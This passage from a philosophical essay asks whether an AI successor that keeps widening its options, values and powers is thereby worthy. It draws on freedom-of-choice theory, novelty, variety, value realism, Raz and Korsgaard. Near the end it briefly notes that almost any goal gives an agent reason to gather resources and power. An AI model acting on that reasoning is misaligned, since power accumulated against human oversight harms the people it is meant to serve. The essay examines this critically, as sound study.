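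By the axioms, a train alone gives as much freedom as a blue bus alone, so the two villages must still be equal if each also gets a red bus, identical to the blue one apart from its paint. Hardly anyone believes this, since people in the second village can only go by bus. Sen raised a different problem, with bad options. By the first axiom, someone forced to hop home on one leg has as much freedom as someone forced to walk home normally. If we measure freedom by counting options, a choice between a bad, an awful and a gruesome option gives as much freedom as a choice between three excellent ones. Sen concluded that we can't judge how much freedom a set of options gives without considering how people value the options in it.

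Ranking menus by the number of dishes can also be explained instrumentally. Kreps's formula gives the same ranking if the diner has one mood for each dish, all the moods are equally likely, and in each mood she enjoys only the matching dish. So someone who ranks menus purely by length might just be extremely unsure what she will want.

Pattanaik and Xu called counting "naive", and their result is most useful as a warning. Anyone who rejects counting must give up an axiom and use more information about the options, usually how similar or how good they are. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compared counting with a criterion based on the *range* of a set. A shop that stocks shoes in sizes 40, 41 and 42 ranks higher by number, while a shop with sizes 36 and 46 ranks higher by range.

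Using range as the replacement, since the expansion criterion also mentions it, would require deciding which differences to measure. If favourite numbers count as a dimension of value, every new devotee created by the shuffling successor stretches the range a little further, so the successor still passes. Considering how good the options are would deal with the shuffling successor properly, but it would also abandon the idea that openness is valuable whatever the options are, which was the reason for turning to non-specific freedom.

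### A door that nobody tries

John Locke described a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. He doesn't know about the lock, and he stays gladly. In a second world, the door is unlocked and everything else happens the same way. Nobody touches the handle in either world, and nobody ever finds out whether the door was locked. Is the second world better?

Many people feel that an unlocked door is better for the man even if he never tries to leave. One reason may be that somebody wronged him by locking him in, but we can remove this by supposing that the wind blew the door shut and jammed the latch. Another is that he *might* have wanted to leave. That is a good reason to prefer unlocked doors in advance, but it is the instrumental reason again, since it depends on the chance that he would have used the door. A third is that people who know they are free to go feel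 differently about staying, but this can't apply if he never learns that the door is locked. Without these reasons, the unlocked door seems to add very little, and perhaps nothing. Bergson might have said that there was never anything there to value, since he thought *Hamlet* became possible only once it had been written.

Another difficulty is that some unrealised possibilities are terrible. Suppose a forgotten bomb lies under a city and never explodes. If possibilities add value simply as possibilities, the bomb makes the city better because more could happen there, which is absurd. If the bomb makes the city worse or makes no difference, then a possibility's value depends on whether the thing that could happen is good, and openness adds nothing by itself.

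Counting possibilities also gives implausible results. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, nearly all of which nobody will ever deal. Adding a joker multiplies that number by 53. If unrealised possibilities were valuable for their own sake, printing jokers would be among the most valuable things anyone could do. A defender can reply that these possibilities are trivial and that only significant ones count. But to tell which are significant, we have to consider what they would be like if realised.

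The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a harder case. A slave whose kindly master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. The mere possibility of interference does seem to matter here, and the case is uncomfortably close to life under a benevolent successor. But Pettit attributes the slave's lack of freedom to his being in another person's power. The remedy is to remove a possibility, by making the master unable to interfere. Someone who finds the case convincing should want a successor that can't dominate anyone, which requires closing off that possibility rather than having more possibilities overall.

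### What is left of the expansion criterion

The case for valuing open possibilities for their own sake is therefore weak, but the instrumental case is strong and preserves much of what attracts people to the expansion criterion. As long as a successor might be wrong about what is good, and might find out, it should avoid irreversible commitments, keep its aims open to revision, and keep the power to act on what it learns. It should also explore to some extent, and try new experiences if that is the only way to compare them with old ones.

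But this is a demand to *keep* the range of options open, and it justifies widening the range only where the likely gains outweigh the drawbacks. Options with no real prospect of being the best for anyone don't count. A successor may permanently close off terrible options, such as the option to torture, because it is hard to imagine learning anything that would make this a mistake. A free people who settle for a quiet life also meet the demand if they can still change their minds.

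If the happiness successor fills the galaxies with one kind of happiness while there is still serious doubt about whether that is best, it destroys an enormous amount of option value. If the convinced hedonist is right, and the successor has good evidence for this, then keeping options open is as useless to it as another year's wait is to a council that already has its survey. It wouldn't need to be certain, but it would need to be very nearly sure, because so much is at stake and little would be lost by waiting. Someone who still thinks it would be wrong to settle on one kind of happiness at that point has to argue that new things are good once they exist.

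## Is something better for being new?

New things usually have other merits. A new song may be beautiful, a new vaccine saves lives, and most people enjoy a surprise. Anyone who defends endless expansion on grounds of novelty has to show that novelty has some value apart from these merits.

Novelty is also different from variety. A thing is new if nothing like it existed before, while a collection is varied if its members differ from one another, whenever they appeared. A successor that made a million kinds of mind on its first day and none afterwards would have a varied world in which nothing new appeared again. Another might make one new kind of mind at a time and let each die out before starting the next, so that it always had something new but never much variety. The expansion criterion calls for a wide range that also keeps widening, but most arguments for it support having a wide range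 much better than they support continuing to widen it.

### A universe with nothing left out

The oldest argument for variety comes from theology. If God is perfectly good and can create anything, why are there worms and stones as well as angels? One answer is that a perfect creator would leave out no kind of thing that could exist. The historian Arthur Lovejoy called this idea the *principle of plenitude*, and his book *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) traces it from Plato to the Romantics. Thomas Aquinas, for example, held that an angel is better than a stone, but that a universe with both is better than one with only angels.

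In his *Theodicy* (1710), the German philosopher G. W. Leibniz asked whether it would be reasonable to fill a library with a thousand fine copies of Virgil. A few years later, in *Monadology*, he compared the universe to a city that looks different from every side. He thought that countless simple substances each reflect the same universe from their own point of view, and that this produces as much variety as possible together with the greatest possible order.

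Neither text praises newness. In an earlier essay, Leibniz described possible things as striving to exist, each in proportion to its perfection. On that view, a creature that cares only about the number 4,018 would have a weak claim to exist, however new it was. A completely full universe would also have no room for anything new. Eighteenth-century writers later came closest to the expansion criterion, when they began to describe a universe that fills up gradually.

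Both versions depend on trusting a creator to have good reasons for including each thing. Lovejoy notes that this idea of value, along with the belief in a full universe, was the main basis for most of the more serious attempts to explain evil. If fullness is good, then fevers and man-eating tigers have their place too. Without faith in the creator, that seems like an objection to the idea that fullness is good.

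### Can anything be new by itself?

G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing has value for its own sake by imagining it existing alone. His best-known use of the test, which Livermore (2024) recalls in *Valuing Diversity*, compares a beautiful world with a hideous one, both uninhabited. Moore thought we would still have reason to prefer the beautiful one. Livermore sees no moral difference between them, because nobody experiences either.

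Novelty does badly on this test. Suppose a composer writes a tune in 1800, and in 2000 another composer, who has never heard it, writes exactly the same notes. If we imagine each tune existing alone, the two are indistinguishable, so they must have the same value. A tune is new only in comparison with earlier ones, just as a person is the tallest in a room only in comparison with the other people there.

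This doesn't settle the matter, since Korsgaard's enamelled frying pan may be worth having for its own sake only because of how it relates to cooking. Chappell likewise holds in *Value Holism* that nobody can determine the value of a momentary state in isolation. So a defender of novelty can apply Moore's test to whole histories. In one history the second composer repeats the first one's tune, and in the other he writes a different tune that is just as good. Many people will prefer the history with two tunes, but they would prefer it just as much if the tunes had appeared in the opposite order or on the same day, so their preference is for variety rather than novelty.

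Coming first seems to matter in some cases. *The Saturation View* (MacAskill, 2026) points out that reaching the South Pole for the first time seems a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth, and that Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica. Yet Robert Falcon Scott reached the Pole only five weeks after Roald Amundsen, and did not know until the end that he had lost the race. Amundsen got the honour, but Scott's walk took no less courage, and it is hard to believe that the five weeks made it less valuable. A replica of *David* copies somebody else's solution, whereas two sculptors who independently carved the same statue would deserve equal admiration. We admire Michelangelo for working the statue out, which he would have done even if someone far away had already carved it.

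Novelty also depends on whose past we count. If aliens wrote *Hamlet* word for word a billion years ago, Shakespeare's play was not new to the universe, and we can't know how much of human culture is new to it. If something only has to be new to whoever experiences it, novelty is very easy to get. The happiness successor could erase its subjects' memories every night so that their one blissful experience would be new to them every morning.

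### A billion copies of one life

The case for variety is stronger when it concerns lives. Livermore imagines a society that sends frozen embryos to other stars, where each ship becomes a permanent colony of about a million people. The society could give every ship identical twins of the same million founders, which is easier and so allows more colonies, or it could create fewer colonies, each with different people.

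There are ordinary reasons to prefer the varied colonies. One unforeseen problem is less likely to destroy them all, and people in identical colonies might lose heart if they knew that thousands of near-copies were pursuing the same projects. Livermore removes both reasons by stipulating that the identical colonies contain more well-being in total, even allowing for the risk, and that the colonists don't mind being copies. He still thinks the varied colonies are better in one respect, because they contain more kinds of experience.

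MacAskill makes a similar comparison between a vast population of very different people, all with excellent lives, and an equally vast population of copies of whichever person is best off. He finds the copies worse, although they rank higher under standard theories of population ethics. For example, if a gardener's life has a welfare of 98, a sailor's 99 and a violinist's 100, three copies of the violinist would rank above one of each.

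1. Raise the gardener and the sailor to 100, and leave their lives otherwise as different as before. Some people gain and nobody loses, so the world is better.
2. Compare this with a world of three identical violinists, each at 100. The welfare levels are the same, so the two worlds are equally good.
3. The three violinists are therefore better than the original gardener, sailor and violinist.

To avoid the conclusion, MacAskill accepts the first two steps only for worlds that contain the same kinds of lives. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that replacing the copies with varied people makes somebody's life worse and nobody's better. MacAskill replies in a follow-up post that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must accept similar trade-offs.

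Some people prefer copies to variety. MacAskill asks them to imagine choosing their own very long life, in which they could either repeat their single best moment forever, without boredom, or have a wide range of wonderful experiences. He thinks most people would choose the range. The philosopher Ben Bramble goes further, holding that purely repeated pleasures add nothing to a life. Travis Timmerman and Felipe Pereira object that this is arbitrary if repeated pains still make a life worse.

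This thought experiment is weaker than it seems. We can stipulate that nobody gets bored, but it is hard to imagine the repeated moment without feeling some of that boredom ourselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Population ethics and the value of variety* suggests that we can dislike such a future without any deep justification, just because we are allowed preferences about the future. If so, variety matters because people like us want it, and a successor's subjects who didn't want it would lose nothing without it. Extending the argument from one life to many also requires another premise. Someone who lives a varied life remembers its parts and can connect them, but nobody lives through all the lives in a varied universe. MacAskill replies that, from an impartial point of view, the boundaries between people matter less than we suppose, but many of his opponents deny this.

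Another reader of his post argued that the size of the copied unit matters. If a good life requires relationships with people unlike oneself, nobody would fill a universe with copies of one person, but they might fill it with copies of a whole improved Earth. The reader did not find that obviously worse than a more varied universe.

### What is a near-duplicate worth?

*Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2017) asks whether living the same life *N* times is worth *N* times as much as living it once, or about the same. MacAskill's answer lies in between. He and the philosopher Christian Tarsney are developing the *Saturation View*, on which each additional life or experience of a similar kind adds a little less value, and the total for that kind never passes a ceiling.

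MacAskill illustrates this with a simple curve on which total welfare *x* of one kind is worth *x*/(*x* + 1), so no number of identical lives can be worth more than 1 in total. Nine identical lives with a welfare of 1 each are worth 9/10 together. If the nine lives are all of different kinds, and we ignore overlap between kinds, they are worth ½ each, or 4.5 in total.

In the version he prefers, the curve is almost straight at first, and he suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the ceiling. This avoids implausible conclusions about today's world, where similar people should count fully. But it also means that a billion copies of one excellent life would be worth almost as much as a billion different ones. His view gives little support to people who feel strongly that the copies are worth much less, unless the numbers are astronomical.

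In his formula, a world's value also depends only on which kinds of experience it contains and how many there are of each, not on when they occur. A successor that made every good kind of experience at once and then stopped would do as well as one that made the same experiences over a billion years. And because the total has an upper limit, a successor that had nearly reached it would gain almost nothing by continuing. The Saturation View therefore gives a successor a reason to create variety, but not to keep creating it for ever.

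Other theories also limit what similar lives can add. In *Eigenism* (2026), the contribution of *M* barely happy newcomers to a flourishing community of *N* depends on the fraction *M*/(*N* + *M*), which never exceeds 1 however large *M* grows. *Eigenism* concludes that adding them would harm the community. Such limits are attractive because they block the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Livermore suspects that part of the repugnance comes from picturing the huge population as a swarm of similar people. He thinks the conclusion is less obviously repugnant if we imagine them as varied as anyone else. To rule it out, MacAskill has to assume that barely good experiences can cover only a small part of the range of possible kinds of experience, and he defends this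 partly on the grounds that it gives the right answer.

If similarity affects value, it can also affect whom we have reason to save. Livermore considers a scarce medicine that could save either a small group with a rare culture or an equal number of people from a large, uniform one. Valuing diversity gives a reason to save the small group. He allows that equal respect for persons may outweigh this reason, but even an outweighed reason will trouble people who think that sharing a common way of life shouldn't count against anyone at all.

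### Interest that runs out

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a world in which superintelligence has gone well and nobody's work is needed any more. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, one answer he considers to the problem of meaning in such a world is that people could try to increase the "interestingness" in the universe.

A mind can be interested in something that isn't interesting. An engineer could design one that stares at a blank wall for a million years, fascinated and never bored, and many of us would still think the wall unworthy of its attention. If that judgement is right, variety matters for more than preventing boredom, and the happiness successor's world lacks something, though its subjects will never notice.

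However, interest may not be enough to replace happiness. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts the works of Shakespeare, which a person might exhaust after a few decades of study, with a cup of tea. Tea offers no great revelations, but the 162,330th cup may be as good as the one before. Someone could reasonably want a future with both kinds of enjoyment, and only the first depends on new material.

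Bostrom's book also makes a forecast that is a problem for the expansion criterion. He expects objective interestingness to peak around the arrival of superintelligence, perhaps stay very high for a decade or so, and then sink far below anything in human history, because the most important discoveries may already have been made by then. The blog post steve.blog (2024), which quotes the passage, calls this patently false. If Bostrom is right, the inventive successor will one day run out of important things to invent, and from then on it can pass the test only by doing what the shuffling successor does. He would be wrong if new kinds of mind keep bringing new kinds of importance. We have no good evidence either way, since nobody has seen a civilisation exhaust its important discoveries.

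### New diseases and new cruelties

Covid-19 was a new disease in 2019, and nobody thought its newness was a point in its favour. Its novelty could still have had a little value that the deaths far outweighed, so a better test is to compare two epidemics that differ only in novelty. Both kill the same number of people and cause the same suffering, but one is a familiar illness and the other is new. If novelty always adds value, the new epidemic is slightly better, and a torturer who invents a method deserves some credit that one using an old method does not, even if their victims suffer equally. Very few people will accept either conclusion.

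Cruelty can also make a whole society more interesting. The LessWrong post *God Mode is Boring* describes an imaginary galaxy of trillions of people modelled on *Game of Thrones*, with complex politics, deep history and beautiful art that comes from struggle, but also slavery and misery. A historian, who wouldn't have to live there, might find it far more absorbing than a peaceful island.

Novelty can therefore add value, at most, to things that are already good. Livermore argues similarly about variety. If rare experiences were good simply for being rare, we could improve the world by replacing someone's pleasant but ordinary life with an unusual agony. He concludes that only the diversity of positive experiences counts, and that suffering is equally bad whether it is common or rare.

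MacAskill is less sure. He has a weak intuition that a hell with a different torture for each person is worse than one in which everybody suffers the same torture. But if each additional instance of similar suffering counts for less, then in a world that already contains enough of it, one barely happy life could justify adding a trillion more victims. He calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and thinks such difficulties are the strongest argument against his theory. Letting suffering add up without limit would avoid this problem, but then certain, enormous suffering could be better than near-certain bliss with a minuscule risk of even more suffering.

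### What the inventive successor has that the shuffling one lacks

Any requirement of continuing novelty rules out the happiness successor. It is much harder to find a novelty requirement that the inventive successor meets and the shuffling successor doesn't.

| What we ask for | Inventive successor | Shuffling successor |
|---|---|---|
| New things | Passes, even if it invents tortures | Passes |
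| New things that are good for someone | Passes if its minds live well | Passes if its creatures enjoy their numbers |
| New things that someone values | Passes if some mind cares about them | Passes, since each creature loves its number |
| New things that are good for someone and significantly different from what exists | Passes if its minds live well | Fails |

Adding a welfare requirement rules out the inventor of tortures but not the creature that spends a contented life thinking about 4,017. Requiring that somebody value each new thing doesn't rule out the creature either, because it values its number more than anything else. As with the bare expansion criterion, only significant difference separates the two successors.

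A rule that discounts only exact copies won't supply that difference. MacAskill rejected the view that two identical experiences are one experience, so that a perfect copy adds nothing, because of what it implies. A copy with one background object in a slightly different shade would count in full, and the best future would consist of endless, nearly identical lives, much like the shuffling successor's. He instead treated near-copies as losing value in the same way as exact ones.

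That requires a way of saying how far apart two lives are. Kent imagines telling an AI that sufficiently similar lives add little value, and points out that the AI would then need definitions of "sufficiently similar" and "little". By default, MacAskill treats the distances between lives as part of the theory of value rather than deriving them from physical or psychological facts, so the only variety that counts is "variety worth having". On this approach, the shuffling successor fails because we have judged that loving 4,017 and loving 4,018 are nearly the same way to live.

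## Are new values created or discovered?

Suppose the creature that loves 4,017 insisted that it had little in common with the one that loves 4,018. Whether it would be mistaken, or we would be for thinking them alike, depends on what values are. People who think untouched wilderness is good for its own sake may have noticed that it was already good long before there were any people, or they may have made it good by caring about it.

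*Realists* about value think that some things are good whatever anyone thinks or wants, so people can discover what is good or get it wrong. *Constructivists* think that things are good because of valuers' attitudes or choices. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, discusses Mark Schroeder's example of two people invited to a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves dancing, so he has a reason to go, while Bradley hates it and has a reason to stay away. Schroeder explains their different reasons by their different desires. A realist would look for some good at the party that Ronnie can enjoy and Bradley can't.

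On a realist view, a successor that keeps finding new values is gaining knowledge. If constructivists are right, every new kind of valuer brings its own values, so the range of values widens easily, but it is harder to explain why anyone should want a wider range.

### An unlimited search

The physicist David Deutsch takes an optimistic realist view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks knowledge in every field, including morality and beauty, grows when people guess at explanations, criticise their guesses and keep the explanations that are hard to alter without spoiling them. He sees no limit to this growth, because each solution reveals better problems.

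Deutsch offers flowers as evidence that beauty is objective. They evolved to attract insects, yet people find them beautiful too. He infers that because flowers and insects are so different, they could signal reliably only through standards of beauty that don't depend on either. The evidence is thin, because carrion flowers attract flies by smelling of rotting meat, and few people find them beautiful.

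If Deutsch is right that values are discovered, finding one doesn't increase the number that exist, just as finding a prime number doesn't increase the number of primes. A successor could come to know more values, but it could also come to hold more merely by collecting false ones. A realist should therefore ask a successor to keep correcting its mistakes about value. Deutsch thinks nobody can ever be sure of having finished, so there would always be a reason to keep looking. But expanding the range of values would then be a means of getting them right.

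He also thinks that a person with enough time and memory could understand anything that any other being can. If so, the gap between us and a successor would not be like the gap between a horseshoe crab and us, and we could learn why its values were good before we shared them. But understanding may not be enough to appreciate those values. A colour-blind physicist can explain the light of a sunset completely and still not see the colours that other people find beautiful.

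### Did evolution lead us to the truth?

The philosopher Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) contains the best-known evolutionary argument against realism:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Parents who thought they had reason to feed their children left more descendants than parents who didn't.
2. Suppose that some things are good independently of anyone's attitudes. Then either selection had no connection with the truth about value, or it favoured people who grasped that truth.
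3. If it had no connection, it pushed our values about as wind and tides push a boat whose captain hopes to reach Bermuda. We would need remarkable luck to have ended up with true ones.
4. If it favoured people who grasped the truth, we need to know how grasping it helped them. The simpler explanation is that people who care for their children leave more children, whether or not such care is good.
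5. So a realist must accept either scepticism about value or a poor scientific explanation, and it is better to give up realism.

Eyesight doesn't face this problem. We have to mention cliffs to explain why animals that could see them survived, but we can explain why people who loved their children left descendants without mentioning that love is good.

A realist can reply that people can correct selection's influence on their values by reasoning about them. Street answers that they can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, which selection has also influenced. Some hedonists reply that we know pain is bad from feeling it, without further argument. If that reply works, it defends very few values, and the happiness successor would accept them.

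Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people lived as hive-bees do, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A realist may say that such people would use "good" for a different property from ours, and that both groups could be speaking truly. This reply keeps independent facts about value, but it no longer determines which property either group should care about.

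The dilemma also applies to AI successors. Training and competition would influence an AI's values, so its confidence that it had discovered a new good would be weak evidence that it had. Agreement among its copies would add little. If civilisations with quite separate histories kept reaching the same surprising conclusions about value, that would be much better evidence for realism.

Street holds that what someone has reason to do follows from the values they already have. On this view, a successor can be mistaken if it misunderstands what its values imply or holds values that conflict. But Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who wanted above all to make others suffer, would have reason to do so. Expansion could likewise be a final aim for a mind whose values led to it, and it would be no error for another mind not to care about expansion. Humans could work out what a successor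 had reason to do without wanting it themselves, and could resist it for reasons based on their own values.

### Values that keep an organism going

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026), explains in more detail how selection gave living things values. An organism must keep producing its own parts or die. Some things help it to do this and others threaten it, and Heylighen takes this difference to be the origin of good and bad. A cell membrane already responds to it by letting in food and keeping out toxins. Animals have *vicarious selectors*, the psychologist Donald Campbell's term for internal mechanisms that rule out an action before it can kill the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry. Selectors make mistakes, since some poisonous fruits taste sweet.

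Humans have many selectors, which often conflict. A hungry person eats without restraint, and a less hungry one remembers wanting to lose weight. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency makes us more adaptable. Competing concerns keep any one selector from going to extremes, and one that has lost out can take over when circumstances change, as fear does when a twig cracks nearby. An agent with a single overriding aim, he argues, would have to work out how every possible sequence of actions would affect that aim. Even chess has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, by his rough figures.

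Chess is also a counterexample. Chess programs have one aim, to win, and the best beat every human while examining a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves, because they estimate well which positions are promising. These estimates act as selectors. A mind in an unpredictable world probably needs many such signals, as Heylighen says, but that doesn't mean it needs many final aims.

Even if it did, plural values would be a means of staying adaptable. A successor would need enough of them to cope with its surroundings, and after that a new value might only get in the way. Its mistaken values would be those that failed to help it survive. Survival is a poor standard for judging a successor, since Heylighen himself traces selfishness and struggles for dominance to natural selection. It does make alien values fairly easy to recognise, because nobody has to share a bacterium's preferences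 to see that sugar is good for it.

Heylighen thinks current AI systems don't have values in this sense, because they don't maintain themselves. In his view, they only have preferences acquired from human text and training. If so, a successor built like them could pass on our values, or create other beings that have values, but it would add none of its own.

### Where would a created value get its authority?

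Friedrich Nietzsche thought people had always created values and should learn to do it knowingly. He wrote in *The Gay Science* (1882) that nature has no value in itself and that we gave it whatever value it has. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), the prophet Zarathustra finds that every people has its own list of goods, and concludes that to value something is to create. This sounds close to the expansion criterion, but Zarathustra also complains that a thousand peoples have had a thousand goals while humanity as a whole still has none.

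Nietzsche thought some created values were better than others. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) he asks whether our moral values have helped or hindered human flourishing. By that standard, a successor could go wrong by creating values that turned it against life, and creating many feeble values would not count as an achievement. Humans might well fail to recognise good new values, since Zarathustra expects people to hate a creator as a lawbreaker.

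The standard of flourishing also needs a source. If Nietzsche created it, someone else can create a different one, and neither is mistaken. If he discovered it, at least one value did not have to be created. The same question would arise for a successor that changed its own standards, as some artificial systems do in a small way.

Christine Korsgaard looks for a standard in the act of choosing. Somewhat simplified, her argument is:

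1. When we choose something for a reason, we take it to be good.
2. A cello would be no good to anyone in a world where nobody could hear, so its goodness depends on the interests of people.
3. Wanting something isn't enough to make it good, since a smoker can want a cigarette that she has every reason to refuse.
4. So what makes our ends good is that we choose them rationally.
5. Whoever relies on the power of rational choice to make ends good must value that power itself, in others as well as in herself.

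Ridge's *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?* quotes Korsgaard's conclusion that "the unconditioned condition of the goodness of anything is rational nature". The final step of her argument is doubtful, because something can give a status without having it, as when a queen who isn't a knight makes other people knights. Korsgaard's *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021) revisits these arguments and raises questions about them.

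If the argument works, new ends are good when those who set them also respect everyone else who can set ends. A successor that invented a new form of torture would then be mistaken to value it, however strongly it did. Humans could recognise new ends without sharing them, just as someone bored by stamps can see that a collector's album matters because it matters to the collector. However, the argument gives no reason to keep adding valuers. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that whatever is good must be good *for* someone. On that view, failing to create a new kind of mind deprives that mind of nothing, because it never exists.

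### Values we may already have

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis proposed that a thing is a value if we would value it under ideal conditions, so something can be a value for us before we know about it. The ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who wishes she had no cravings doesn't value her cigarettes. To find out whether solitude is a value, someone would imagine it as fully as she can and notice whether she wants to want it.

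Nick Bostrom used this theory in *Transhumanist Values* (2005) to argue that people have a stake in states they can't imagine:

1. Something is a value for you if you would want to want it, were you perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible.
2. Humans lack the senses and mental capacities they would need to be fully acquainted with some posthuman ways of living.
3. So some of these ways of living may be values for us now, because of dispositions we already have, although we don't currently want them.
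4. We can therefore explore them without abandoning our present values.

If humans already value whatever they would come to value after gaining new capacities, that would answer the objection that they have no reason to care about goods they can't grasp. Consider a woman deaf from birth who would love music if surgery gave her hearing. It seems natural to say that music was already a good she was missing. But suppose a surgeon could also fit an implant that made anyone who wore it want to want to count paving stones. We are already disposed to value counting paving stones if we get the implant, but hardly anyone would infer that we value it now.

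The difference seems to be that hearing acquaints the woman with music, while the implant only installs a desire. Becoming posthuman might require so many changes that nobody could tell which ones acquainted a person with a value and which installed a desire. Lewis's test also fails where Bostrom most needs it, because no one can fully imagine a state that requires a sense she lacks. The argument shows that values we haven't imagined may be ours, but not how many. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, treats Bostrom as the most articulate defender of the broader claim that we should become posthuman because posthumans would be better off, and finds the case for it deficient on several counts.

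On Lewis's theory, a successor is mistaken to value something if it would stop valuing it once it knew it better. Expansion would be a final aim for us only if we would want to want it after getting to know what it produces, including the shuffling successor's output. This depends on who counts as "we". Bostrom was writing about people who improve themselves, whose dispositions would connect them with what they became. An AI without that connection might have values that no human would come to share, however well they knew them. We could then recognise that these were values for the AI without their being values for us.

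### A map of possible value systems

The philosopher John Danaher asks which value systems there could be, rather than where values come from. In a 2021 paper he calls this study *axiological futurism* (axiology is the theory of what is good and bad). *Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) sets out the four parts that Danaher finds in moral systems. Most of the changes in the last column are familiar.

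| Part of a value system | What it settles | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| List of goods and bads | What counts as good or bad | Sustainability becomes a value in its own right |
| Agents and patients | Who has duties, and who matters | People give more moral weight to some other species |
| Internal relations | Which goods come before others | Privacy starts to outrank convenience |
| Pattern of outcome | How goods should be distributed | The aim moves from the largest total to enough for everyone |

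Danaher divides the map further by looking at single values. Ideas of equality, for example, can score high or low on equality of opportunity and high or low on equality of outcome, which gives four combinations. He accepts that many possible systems aren't worth studying, such as one in which the pleasure of scratching one's knees is the only good.

Danaher also suggests that any system draws on much the same goods, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship, beauty, health and food. If so, expansion would eventually run out. Ten goods can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, so a successor that adopted a new ranking each year would exhaust them in 3.6 million years. It would also only be reordering existing goods, as the shuffling successor does. Hopster objects that history looks more open-ended than this. He doubts that sustainability reduces to anything on Danaher's list, and notes that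 people clearly articulated it as a value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Values can also fade, as chastity has in much of the West since the 1960s.

Neither philosopher needs to say whether expansion is good. A value system that prizes expansion is one more place on the map, and a successor can't make a mistake just by holding it. Mapping a system only requires describing it, so humans could at least recognise systems they didn't share. Hopster would limit forecasts to *realistic possibilities*, those with positive support from a known mechanism or a historical precedent, and would have people concentrate on those with serious risks. That is sensible advice for the next few decades, but it gives little help with an AI whose values would have no precedent.

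### How opera became good

If sustainability really is a new value, we still need to know how a value can begin at a particular time without being good merely because people say so. In *The Practice of Value*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2001) answers that some values exist only if people have, at some time, had a practice that sustains them. In such a practice, people behave roughly as they would if they were aware of the value, and they do so because they think it worthwhile, even if they understand the value poorly. The practice of opera, for example, includes performing and attending operas, teaching singers, and talking and writing about the results. Raz thinks excellence in opera did not exist before there were practices like these. He finds it odd to suppose that Haydn discovered a previously unnoticed kind of excellence when he transformed the string quartet.

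Raz thinks that once a value exists, it no longer needs the practice that gave rise to it. Greek tragedy is still excellent, though the practices behind it died out long ago. He also thinks a value can apply where people don't accept it. This is his answer to the charge of relativism, the view that a thing is good only in societies or from perspectives that approve of it.

A second objection is that the view is conservative, because it seems to approve of whatever people already practise. Raz replies that a practice is necessary for these values but doesn't guarantee that what it sustains is good. The practices that made close friendship possible also made new kinds of betrayal possible. People still have to argue about which practices sustain something good, using all the ideas and information they have.

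Raz distinguishes values from conventions, though critics may also say that he turns every value into a convention. He points out that flowers make suitable birthday presents partly because others think so, but nobody thinks lilies are beautiful *because* others admire them. Similarly, opera needed a practice to exist, but its merits lie in things like how words and music enrich each other.

Another objection is that practices only give us access to values that exist without them. Raz grants this for the beauty of mountains, which presumably existed before anyone had the concepts to appreciate it. But he thinks art forms are different, because a standard of success is part of what makes something an opera, so the standard began when the art form did. He also concedes that it is awkward to speak of values "existing", and for many values he prefers to ask when they have a point.

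In *The Dependence of Value on Humanity*, a comment on Raz's lectures, Korsgaard (2003) disputes the priority he gives to practices. She argues that the ultimate source of value is humanity, meaning the power to set ends. Raz agrees that the value of people doesn't depend on any practice, and he makes the same exception for simple sensory pleasure, natural beauty and many values that enable others, such as freedom. But he reverses her explanation, because he thinks valuers are special for their ability to respond to values. His reply, published alongside the comments, is organized by theme rather than by critic.

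Raz's account gives the criterion a workable idea of a new value. He says that many specific values are distinctive mixtures of more general ones. A romantic comedy can combine optimism, generosity about people and a good plot, and we judge it as a romantic comedy. A Byzantine church and a Gothic church can both be excellent, although the features that make the first a fine Byzantine church would spoil the second. A successor's new art could likewise have its own standard and still be good without qualification. Devotion to the number 4,017 would fare badly, even if a whole society practised it, because it is hard to name any general goods that it combines. Raz's exception for people also matters, because it means that a successor culture in which nobody thought humans mattered would be wrong about them.

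Yet Raz gives little support to expansion as a final aim. He thinks the value of a novel that nobody will ever read goes unfulfilled, but that this isn't true of a wonderful friendship that never comes about, because there is nothing yet whose value could go unfulfilled. By the same reasoning, no value goes unfulfilled in a universe where some undreamt-of art never exists. Raz does allow that a person with no friends may have a poorer life. Similarly, new practices could be worth starting because they would make somebody's life better.

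He also thinks new values take time. People have often abandoned familiar values for a revolutionary vision, which rarely comes true as intended. New goods take a definite shape only after many repeated actions and interactions, and the result often surprises the people who started them. A successor couldn't design a thousand values overnight, and one that replaced its practices every few hours might never let any of them become a value.

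The same slowness affects whether humans could recognise what a successor values. For Raz, understanding a value is like being a good judge of wine, which takes more than the kind of knowledge found in a bus timetable. Much of it is hard to put into words, and people learn it through personal contact. Humans might learn a successor's arts by living among those who practised them, if human senses allowed it. Humans can still learn Greek tragedy from surviving texts, but they have parents and fear death, as its first audiences did, and they may not share such experiences with a successor.

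## Is expanding powers different from gathering resources?

People could observe what a successor is able to do even if they never learned to appreciate its values, so its powers seem the easiest part of the expansion criterion to check. The objection is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gain resources and options. The happiness successor, for example, needs energy to pursue its goal. If worthless successors expand their powers just as worthy ones do, we learn very little about a successor's worth from seeing its powers expand.

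### Why different goals call for the same means

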